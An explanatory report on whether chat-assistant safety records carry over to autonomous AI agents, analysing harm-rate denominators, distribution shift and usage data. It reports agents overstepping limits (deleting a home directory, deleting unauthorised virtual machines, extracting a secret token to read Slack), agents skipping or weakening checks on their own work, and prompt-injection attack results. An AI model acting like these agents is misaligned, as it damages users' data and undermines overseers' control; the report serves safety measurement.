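# Whether safety evidence from chat assistants applies to autonomous AI agents

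## What a safety record from chat use measures, and what changes with agents

Companies that build large language models have a lot of evidence about how those models behave with the public. Much of it comes from conversations, in which the model replies to a person's request and the person decides what to do with the reply. The same models now also work as agents that run code, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf, and this work makes up a growing share of their use. Developers, customers and regulators therefore need to know how far the evidence from conversations applies to agents.

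Suppose a programmer asks a chat assistant how to clear out some temporary files, and it answers with a command that would erase the programmer's entire home directory. Nothing happens until the programmer runs the command, and a careful programmer will spot the mistake first. An agent can run such a command itself. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task in July 2026. Shumer stopped the process partway through.

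OpenAI looked into a handful of similar reports, and Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described the usual sequence in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). The user had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a sealed-off area where mistakes do no damage) and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine the variable that holds the home directory's location in order to create a temporary folder, then deleted the home directory by mistake. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* pointed out that a person usually has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it has any effect, while a coding agent can carry out the mistake on its own.

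### Terms and the harm rate

Field evidence is what people observe of a system in real use, as opposed to tests. A chat assistant is a model whose output a person reads before deciding what to do with it. "Agent" has no agreed definition, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, defines it as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A tool call is one such action. Exposure is the amount of use in which a given harm could have occurred. For wrongly deleted files, exposure includes only use in which the model could delete files, no matter how many other conversations it had.

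The harm rate is then a fraction:

$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{number of harmful events}}{\text{exposure}}$$

For chat, the top of this fraction is usually the number of replies that break the developer's policies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety testing, estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. To make this forecast, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the results automatically. OpenAI also forecasts deceptive replies, in which the model overstates what work it has done, hides its uncertainty or makes up facts. It uses user reports too, testing new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors. These conversations are selected hard cases, so their error rates do not describe ordinary use.

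All of these are counts of text. A grader can label a reply as harassment without knowing whether it hurt anyone, or label an answer as wrong without knowing whether anyone relied on it. So even for chat, the count is a proxy for harm, and a reasonable one when the words themselves cause the harm.

Developers count agent work differently. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks and counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 such actions by GPT-6 Astra, or 63 per 100,000 tasks, and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing Astra's rate with the 8.6 per 100,000 for harassment doesn't show how much more dangerous the agent is, because the harassment rate is per turn and the two rates count different kinds of harm.

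### What changes when the model has tools

An agent acts, it works through many steps, it reads text that strangers wrote, it holds permissions, and fewer people look at each step.

Most of agents' actions are harmless. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The number of steps an agent takes varies widely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic saw the 99.9th percentile rise from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. In a run that long, an early wrong assumption can affect all the later work before anyone reads any of it.

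A chat assistant mostly reads what its user types, although one with web search also reads web pages. An agent routinely reads web pages, emails and files, and an attacker can plant instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

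Permissions matter because an agent can use them for things the user didn't have in mind. In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, though nobody in the conversation had explicitly allowed it to extract the token.

Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving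 each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That may work well in software, where people can test the result, and less well elsewhere.

### Three forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people gathered evidence and those in which they apply it. To see how one affects a harm rate, it helps to write the rate as an average over situations. If $p(x)$ is the share of use that falls to situation $x$, and $h(x)$ is the chance of harm in that situation, then

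$$\text{harm rate} = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x)$$

The simplest change is in how often each situation comes up. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of chat use is help with writing, where something goes wrong once in 100,000 turns, and 10% is help with computer commands, where something goes wrong 20 times in 100,000. The overall rate is 2.9 per 100,000. If the shares swap and the model stays the same, the rate rises to 18.1, about six times as high.

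A shift can also change $h(x)$ itself, when the same situations lead to different consequences. For example, the request "Clean the folder" produces advice in chat but can produce a deletion when the model has tools. OpenAI warned in the safety documentation for its earlier GPT-5.3-Codex model that such simple instructions can mask dangerous commands.

Agents also get into situations that never arise in text-only conversation, such as being partway through a deletion. OpenAI describes a case in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server). The model could not find them where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files.

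Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned these forms into a sum. They wrote it for prediction errors, but the arithmetic is the same for harms. Let $P$ be the old use, $Q$ the new use, and $S$ a mix of the situations that are common in both. The change in the rate is

$$\big(E_S[h_P]-E_P[h_P]\big)+E_S[h_Q-h_P]+\big(E_Q[h_Q]-E_S[h_Q]\big)$$

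where $E_S[h_P]$ means the average, over the shared situations, of the chance of harm in the old use. The opening bracket captures a greater frequency of situations that were already difficult. The middle term captures a different outcome in the same situation, and the closing bracket captures situations that were rare or absent before. Their example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more of the people whom the model already found hard to classify, in which case reweighting the old data may be enough. Similar people might have different chances of a job in the two states, or Maryland might have groups that the West Virginia data barely contained. Either of those would probably mean collecting new data.

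For agents, the main difficulty is that two of the sum's three terms contain $h_Q$, the chance of harm in the new use. We can get $h_P$ from a chat record and the frequencies from the new usage mix (the share of use that goes to each kind of task). But we can get $h_Q$ from the chat record only by assuming that it equals $h_P$, and that assumption helps only where the old and new situations overlap.

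An average can also barely change while performance drops sharply in some subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for such subgroups. The file deletions look like this sort of problem, because they clustered among users who had granted full access and switched off the protections. An average over all users would have diluted them.

### Four conditions for carrying a record over

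A chat record would carry over to an agent if exposure in the two uses was comparable, the same harms were possible, the model behaved in the same way, and people checked its output as effectively. For any one kind of harm, these enter a simple product:

$$\text{expected harms} = \text{exposure} \times \text{rate of dangerous errors} \times (1 - \text{catch rate})$$

The catch rate is the share of dangerous errors that a supervising human stops. The condition about possible harms determines which kinds of harm need to be listed separately.

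Exposure is hard to compare between chat assistants and agents partly because developers count it in different units. OpenAI reports turns for ChatGPT and tasks for its coding agent, while Anthropic counts tool calls because it cannot reliably join its outside customers' requests into whole sessions. No fixed rate converts one of these units into another. Exposure matters even when a developer has seen no harm, because a count of zero only sets an upper limit on the rate of harm, and that limit depends on the amount of exposure.

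Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that harms from chat and harms from agents' actions differ in kind. In chat, the harm is in the output, so a defamatory paragraph is defamatory whoever asked for it. Whether an action is harmful depends on whether it exceeds the authority the user granted. For example, the text of a command to delete user 7731 is harmless, and running it does damage only if nobody entitled to request the deletion did so. A grader who reads only the text can therefore miss the harm. Li and Zhao also say that the granted authority is absent from what the model reads, which seems too strong. In the virtual machine case, the user had named the three machines to delete, and the model deleted others anyway.

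Some direct evidence suggests that models behave differently as agents than they do in chat. In its replay of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and would conceal its uncertainty 10% less often. In the replay of coding tasks, the new model took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Anyone who predicted its coding behaviour from the chat figures would have wrongly expected an improvement. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which tested for such differences more deliberately, found that some models refused a request in words but still attempted the forbidden tool call.

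Human checks are the easiest of the four to overlook, because in chat they happen without anyone arranging them. If readers stop nine dangerous errors in ten, the resulting harm is a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and a developer who sees only the harm will wrongly attribute that reduction to the model. In the sum that Cai and colleagues use, losing a check would change the middle term, because the same situation would lead to a different outcome even though the model had not changed. An agent can also have an approval button without anyone really checking its proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where approval is a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate, and calls for evidence such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

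When one of these conditions doesn't hold, the failure rate measured in chat is no longer an estimate of the rate for agents. The rate for agents could be lower. For instance, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and some of those questions presumably prevent mistakes.

### Chat and agent use shade into each other

AI products differ in their degree of autonomy and don't divide neatly into chat assistants and agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, uses a scale from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only observes. It rates chat-first assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt, and it notes that autonomy can vary substantially within a single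 product. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several rival scales, one of which runs from a tool under full human control to a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's own tests now include a category for ordinary chats in which the user has connected plugins and the model can act through them, so some of what a developer counts as chat use is already agent use.

A single model's rate of harmful outcomes also depends on its set-up. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on deliberately tricky office tasks, and 18.8% ended in an outcome such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak. When the model had written instructions on when to pause for the user's approval, 8.0% did. A developer who wants to reuse a safety record therefore has to sort it by what the model could do in each session and who was checking, because the product's name doesn't reliably show either.

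## How far AI use has moved from conversation to delegated work

The share of AI use that is now delegated work depends on the unit of measurement. Published figures range from under 1% to over 99%, and both extremes come from one study of one company's products.

### OpenAI's figures for Codex and ChatGPT

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how people use ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. All six authors worked on it as OpenAI staff or contractors, which gave them access to the company's usage records. They split users into individuals on personal plans, organisational users on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. Automated classifiers labelled the requests, so the researchers did not read the messages.

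Codex's weekly users more than quintupled between January and June 2026. In the four weeks to June 11, use looked like this:

| Population | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% |

Output tokens are the units of text, often words or parts of words, that a model writes. The two columns differ because Codex users generate a lot of text with it. An agent writes commands, code and notes at every step of a job, while a chat assistant mostly writes one reply at a time. The figures for individuals imply that the average Codex user generated roughly 20 or more times as much text in Codex as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT.

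The same gap appears within individual professions. In firms where Johnston and colleagues knew people's job titles, the average engineer produced 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the individual average was 1.9% and the share of all tokens was 17.6%.

OpenAI's workers are an extreme case because they have no usage limits, know the tools well, and were trained by the company to use Codex across their work. But their use in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of organisational customers in mid-2026, so other firms may be heading in the same direction. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of output tokens rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. A company that spends a quarter collecting safety evidence could find that its usage mix has changed before it finishes.

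Which product someone uses is also an imperfect guide to whether they are using an agent. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one tool, such as web browsing or running code, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. At these rates, Codex would account for most turns with tools only if it supplied more than about 27% of the two products' combined turns. Few individual users use Codex, so ChatGPT may well still account for most of their turns with tools. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is a rough proxy, because some tool calls occur in simple conversations.

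### Longer tasks and longer runs

People are also delegating larger tasks. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

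These estimates come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The measure also rises when people send more requests, since each one is another chance to ask for a long task, so the increase probably overstates how much the typical request has grown. Users seem to delegate the most at the start of a session, before they have seen any results. The opening turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work.

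Agent running time varies widely between users. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, because the hours of agents running at the same time are added together. That week, 28.6% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at least one time, while about two thirds of users outside the company never ran two at once.

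Similarly, the longest Claude Code runs nearly doubled in length in late 2025, but Anthropic found that run length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that experienced users were trusting the agent with more, alongside improvements to the product. After mid-January 2026, the longest runs became somewhat shorter while the user base doubled. Newcomers probably made heavy users a smaller share of the total, so the number of long runs could still have grown even as run length at the top percentiles fell.

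Run length is a loose measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Total hours are another measure. In a later study of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

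### Automation and augmentation in Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Claude sorts each conversation into one of five types, which Anthropic groups as either automation or augmentation. Automation includes directive conversations, in which the user sets a task, such as a translation, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. It also includes feedback loops, in which the user hands over a task and sends the result back for changes. Augmentation includes task iteration, in which the user and Claude refine something together; validation, in which the user gets feedback on work; and learning.

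On Claude.ai, the company's chat product, augmentation and automation have each stayed close to half of conversations. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that augmentation made up 56% of conversations in January 2025, 47% in August and 52% in November. Directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% between January and August, then fell to 32% in November. By February 2026 augmentation was at 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so the shift toward automation in the first eight months of 2025 had not continued.

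Developers mostly use Claude through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of business use of its API as automation, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), an economics paper on delegating work to agents, cautions against treating the 77% as the share of business tasks done by agents, because the figure counts conversations from selected users, and measuring national coverage would require representative records of delegated work. Anthropic notes that the sample also leaves out developers who use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

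Another difficulty is that automation in this sense has little to do with tools. A request to translate a document counts as automation even if Claude can only write text, while an afternoon a programmer spends correcting an agent as it edits a live system may count as augmentation.

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that the share of API use classified as automation fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, even though agent use was growing. PPC Land attributed the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified. A change in the makeup of the sample seems at least as likely. Anthropic says in the same report that Claude Code had become a large share of the sampled API traffic, and that it splits coding work into smaller calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Many of those calls come from sessions that a person is steering, and one call from such a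 session can look like collaboration.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 77% of requests from ordinary business software count as automation, and 40% of those from Claude Code, an agent, do. If Claude Code goes from none of the sample to half of it, the agent's arrival lowers the overall automation share from 77% to 58.5%, even though no customer has changed anything.

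This shift also changes the mix of tasks left in chat. After August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations. If these trends continue, chat data will include less of the work that agents do, so new chat data will be less informative about agents than old chat data.

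### The autonomy gap between Claude Code and chat

By the June 2026 edition, Anthropic had decided that chat transcripts no longer captured how people used its models, and it measured delegation more directly. A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer, while apps, games and presentations scored high because they leave many choices open. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than the combined group of chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

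The gap could arise because people ask Claude Code for different things, or because they delegate the same things more fully. Let $w_A(k)$ and $w_C(k)$ be the shares of Claude Code sessions and of chat sessions that produce output $k$, and let $a_A(k)$ and $a_C(k)$ be the average autonomy for that output in each. One standard way to split the gap is

$$\text{gap}=\sum_k \bar w(k)\,\big[a_A(k)-a_C(k)\big]+\sum_k \big[w_A(k)-w_C(k)\big]\,\bar a(k)$$

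where a bar means the average of the two products' values. The first sum measures fuller delegation of the same outputs, and the second measures the different mix of outputs. Anthropic attributes about two thirds of the gap to fuller delegation and the remaining third to the mix, which comes to roughly 0.25 and 0.12 points.

People delegate blog posts more fully in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt, though the requests were similar. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, including scripts and code snippets, where the gap was 0.53 points.

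Stronger models don't fully explain the gap. Claude Code ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. But a gap of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models. The product and people's habits in using it seem to matter more than the model.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much more could go wrong at 3.4 than at 3.0 on a scale like this. The gap would probably be larger if Cowork were not counted with chat. The split is more useful than the total, because a developer who adjusted a safety record from chat only for the different mix of outputs would miss most of the difference in autonomy.

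### What agents' tools can do

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the roughly one million tool calls in Anthropic's autonomy study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The study's finding that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible therefore depends heavily on programming, where people can often test a change and undo it. The share of irreversible actions could be different for an agent that works in sales or finance.

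The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic lists. It covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated file edits, than to agents that finish a job in one or two consequential steps. Claude judged risk and reversibility from the surrounding text and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Some of the riskiest-looking groups of calls were probably security tests, and a financial trade in the data may never have gone through. These errors have opposing effects, so the 0.8% figure could be too high or too low.

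Agents' tools have also been changing. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Tools that change something, rather than only read or look things up, rose from 27% of downloads in January 2025 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, which give an agent access to unconstrained environments, rose from 41% to 50%. Downloads don't show whether or how often anyone ran the tools, but developers were clearly equipping more agents to make changes.

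### Evidence from outside the two companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each have data only on their own customers, whereas OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to more than 400 models from many developers and handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenRouter's records and counted tokens as agentic when the model's response ended in a call to an outside tool. By that definition, the agentic share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 53.9% in April 2026 and 76.8% in September 2026.

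Agentic use rose about 200-fold over that year, from 1.8 trillion to 371 trillion tokens a month. Non-agentic use, including conversation, rose nearly sixfold, from 19.6 trillion to 112 trillion. Developers are still gathering evidence about non-agentic use quickly, but it covers a falling share of total use.

Agent and coding work makes up a smaller share of requests than of tokens. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, Borri and colleagues found that agent tasks and coding together used 66.5% of tokens. But an average agent request used about 48,000 tokens and a coding request 61,000, compared with 9,500 for everything else. Those averages imply that agent and coding work made up only about a quarter of requests.

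Part of the reason is that an agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total, only 10,000 of them new. Platforms can store the repeated part and charge less for it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which also draws on OpenRouter's data, found that the agentic share of spending rose much more slowly than the agentic share of tokens. OpenAI's figures count only output tokens, so this repetition doesn't inflate them.

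Traceable AI involvement in public software projects has grown. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched for the signatures that coding agents leave on commits, which are saved changes to a project. In the projects it tracked, commits attributed to AI grew from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding conventional bots. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, in more than a thousand repositories. The average share with traceable AI involvement rose from 10.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.8% in the second.

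Both counts miss agents that leave no signature, and the second also misses code copied from a chatbot, so the true shares are probably higher. They are still far below the token figures, which fits with agents using a lot of text per finished piece of work.

### Which measure matters for risk

In mid-2026, only a minority of users outside the companies that build the models delegated work to AI, but delegated work already accounted for most of the tokens organisations used. Good counts of completed tasks exist only for software, where traceable AI work made up between a fifteenth and a sixth of changes in the first half of the year. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking the complexity of delegated tasks, how long agents run and how many are at work.

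Those would be better measures of how much work people delegate, but still poor measures of danger. One agent might write a million tokens while editing files that its user can easily restore, and another might send a payment to the wrong account in only a few hundred. The relevant measure of risk is still exposure, which for an agent is the number of actions that could have caused the harm in question.

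Even a small share of irreversible actions adds up over a long run. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible and they fall at random, a run of 100 calls has about a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice they will cluster in certain jobs, so many runs will contain none and some will contain dozens. The closest public figures to a count of irreversible actions appear to be Anthropic's sample of tool calls and the download counts for tools, but download counts don't show what agents did with the tools.

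## Why counts of conversations do not measure agents' exposure to risk

The number of conversations is a poor measure of exposure when some conversations contain hundreds of opportunities for harm and others contain none. If a developer reports one harm per million conversations, a request for a recipe and a session in which an agent makes 300 changes to a company's website each count as one conversation.

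### The same events under different denominators

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected real sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, an average of about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session.

The research group Transluce checked some of these sessions for what it calls monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, it reports severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. If that rate held for the whole dataset, and each affected session had one severe event, there would be about 340 events:

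| Denominator | Amount of use | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Session | 18,000 | 1 in 53 |
| User prompt | 229,000 | 1 in 670 |
| Tool call | 2 million | 1 in 5,900 |

All three rates are correct, and a developer who wanted to report a low rate could choose the last. Counting by user gives a different result, because one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. That user's instructions contained explicit rules about code review, so there were more rules the agent could break.

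The choice of denominator can also change how two ways of working compare. Baumann and colleagues compared "vibe coding", in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the user saves to the project, with sessions in which the user and the agent both write code. Vibe coding introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per saved line, but it also used roughly three times as many tokens and took about twice as long per line. It therefore introduced about 1.6 times as many vulnerabilities per hour and nearly the same number per token. These conversions are rough because they combine medians with an overall rate.

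Tokens and hours measure risk only loosely, as the previous section explained, and a rate per hour can make a risk sound smaller than it is. Anthropic reports that the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, or about 1,000 hours in a working year. If a serious error happened once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure), nearly one user in ten would have one each year.

A rate per task is probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to delegate a job, because it can be compared with a person's rate on the same job. It is also fairer to agents than a rate per session, since one agent session may accomplish as much as dozens of chats. However, tasks vary widely in size, which weakens the measure.

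The best denominator for comparing how dangerous two systems are is the number of opportunities for the particular harm. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) planted hazards in a simulated set of nine apps, including instructions hidden in records that someone other than the user could edit, and logged whether the hidden text reached the agent. Agents followed the planted instructions in 20.4% of the runs in which they read them and 0.2% of the runs in which they did not. If agents had read the text in half of all runs, the rate over all runs would have been about 10%. An agent that read fewer records would have had a lower rate, even if it was just as easy to fool.

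The rate of monitor evasion has the same problem. Transluce notes that many coding sessions involve no monitoring or review, so evasion can't occur in them. If a quarter of sessions had a review step, the 1.9% rate across all sessions would be 7.6% among those where evasion was possible.

### Averages over a changing mix

Suppose that chat causes one harm per million sessions and agents cause 200. If agents make up a share $s$ of sessions, the overall rate per million is

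$$(1-s)\times 1 + s\times 200 = 1+199s$$

When agents account for 1% of sessions, the overall rate is about 3 harms per million sessions. At 20%, it is about 41, almost 14 times as high, though neither product has changed. A developer who applied the old average to the next 100 million sessions would expect about 300 harms, but about 4,100 would occur.

Even before the mix changed, the old average was three times the rate for chat and about a 67th of the rate for agents, so it described both products badly. Agents already caused two thirds of all the harm at 1% of use, and at 20% they would cause 98% of it.

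An overall rate can also rise while the products become safer. If the developer halved the agents' rate to 100 per million while their share of use grew from 1% to 20%, the overall rate would still rise sevenfold, to about 21 per million. An overall rate can also hide a change in chat. If the agents' rate stayed at 200 per million and chat's rate doubled after agents had reached 20% of use, the overall rate would rise only from 40.8 to 41.6, which would be easy to miss. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of use avoids both problems.

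Agents' share of use has to be in the same unit as the harm rates. If agents account for 1% of sessions but 16.5% of tokens (Codex's token share among OpenAI's individual users), putting the token share into the formula above gives 34 harms per million sessions instead of the correct 3.

### How small risks add up over a long task

A chat reply gives the user one thing to check, while an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. If each step has a chance $p$ of a harmful error, and the steps are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps go well is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one error is therefore

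$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, this comes to about 0.2% over 200 steps, or one task in 500, and 9.5% over 10,000 steps. When the result is small, it is close to $n$ times $p$.

Agents could therefore be far more dangerous than chat per session without being more dangerous per step. In the mixture example, agents caused 200 times as many harms per session as chat. A model with the same chance of error at every step would produce that ratio if a chat involved one consequential step and an agent's task involved 200.

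An agent's real steps are not independent, and the risk varies from step to step. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed incidents involving agents and ran five models through them. Differences between the reconstructed situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, compared with 2% for differences between models. In one group of sessions that contained the original hazard, the models caused harm 85% to 98% of the time. The chance of error in those situations is far above 1 in 100,000, though it may be much lower than that on an ordinary task.

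When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks go wrong than the formula predicts from the average. If one task in 1,000 is hazardous, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and the rest carry no risk, the average over all steps is still 1 in 100,000. But a hazardous task of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one error, so about 0.087% of all tasks go wrong, less than half of the 0.2% calculated above. The total number of errors is unchanged, but the tasks that go wrong have more than two each on average.

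Clustering also concentrates problems on some users. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and found that problems persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same project. Someone whose project suits the agent badly is likely to keep having trouble, even if the average rate of problems is low.

Other effects raise the risk of long tasks above the formula's result. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs until it trained them to do better. A model that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle also has more chances to do something its user would not want. If a developer measures $p$ on 100-step tasks, and the chance of error per step is five times as high in the next 100 steps, the risk for a 200-step task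 is 0.6%, three times the formula's figure.

OpenAI also points out that every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A count of faulty steps would miss such a case. It would also include mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired before they caused lasting harm.

### What a count of zero can show

Developers would like to be able to say that a serious harm has never happened. How much that is worth depends on how many opportunities there were. If the true chance of harm is $p$ per opportunity, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent opportunities is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

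$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A harm that never appears in 18,000 sessions, the size of the SWE-chat dataset, could still happen as often as once in 6,000 sessions. Showing that the rate is below one per million would take 3 million sessions without a case.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million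 miles. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

AI developers can collect sessions much faster than carmakers can collect miles, so for many harms they can collect enough. The harder problem is that the calculation treats every opportunity as an independent trial. The 2 million tool calls in SWE-chat came from about 18,000 sessions, and calls in the same session share a user, a project and often the same mistaken assumption. A common rough correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of calls per session and $\rho$ measures how similar calls within a session are, from 0 to 1. With 111 calls per session and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, the 2 million calls are equivalent to about 167,000 independent ones. The upper limit on the rate of an event that never occurred then rises from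 1.5 per million calls to 18.

The calculation fails for a structural zero, a count of zero for an event that could not have happened. If a model never deleted a database in a billion text-only conversations, the formula gives an upper limit of three deletions per billion conversations. But the model had no means of deleting anything, so the number of opportunities was zero. When $n$ is zero, $(1-p)^n$ equals 1 for every value of $p$, so the record is equally likely whether the agent is perfectly safe or very dangerous.

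Most records will fall in between. If 10,000 of the billion conversations had given the model access to a database, the limit would be 3 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher than the limit calculated from all conversations. A developer who has not recorded which tools were available in each session can't do this calculation.

### Weighting harms by severity

A harm rate counts a rude reply and a lost database as one event each. To include severity, an analyst can multiply the rate of each kind of harm by the average loss it causes and add up the results:

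$$\text{expected loss}=\sum_k r_k\,L_k$$

where $r_k$ is the rate of harm $k$ and $L_k$ is its average loss. Suppose chat produces 100 rude replies per million sessions, each with a loss of 1 unit. Agents produce only ten harmful events per million, of which nine are bad edits that cost 10 units each and one is a lost database that costs 50,000. By the count, agents are ten times safer. By expected loss, they are about 500 times worse.

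Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the coding agent failures in their data wasted users' effort or reduced their trust but did not irreversibly damage a system. Their severity labels are not very reliable, though. The language model that assigned them matched the label two experts had settled on in only 64% of cases, and the experts themselves initially agreed in 71%.

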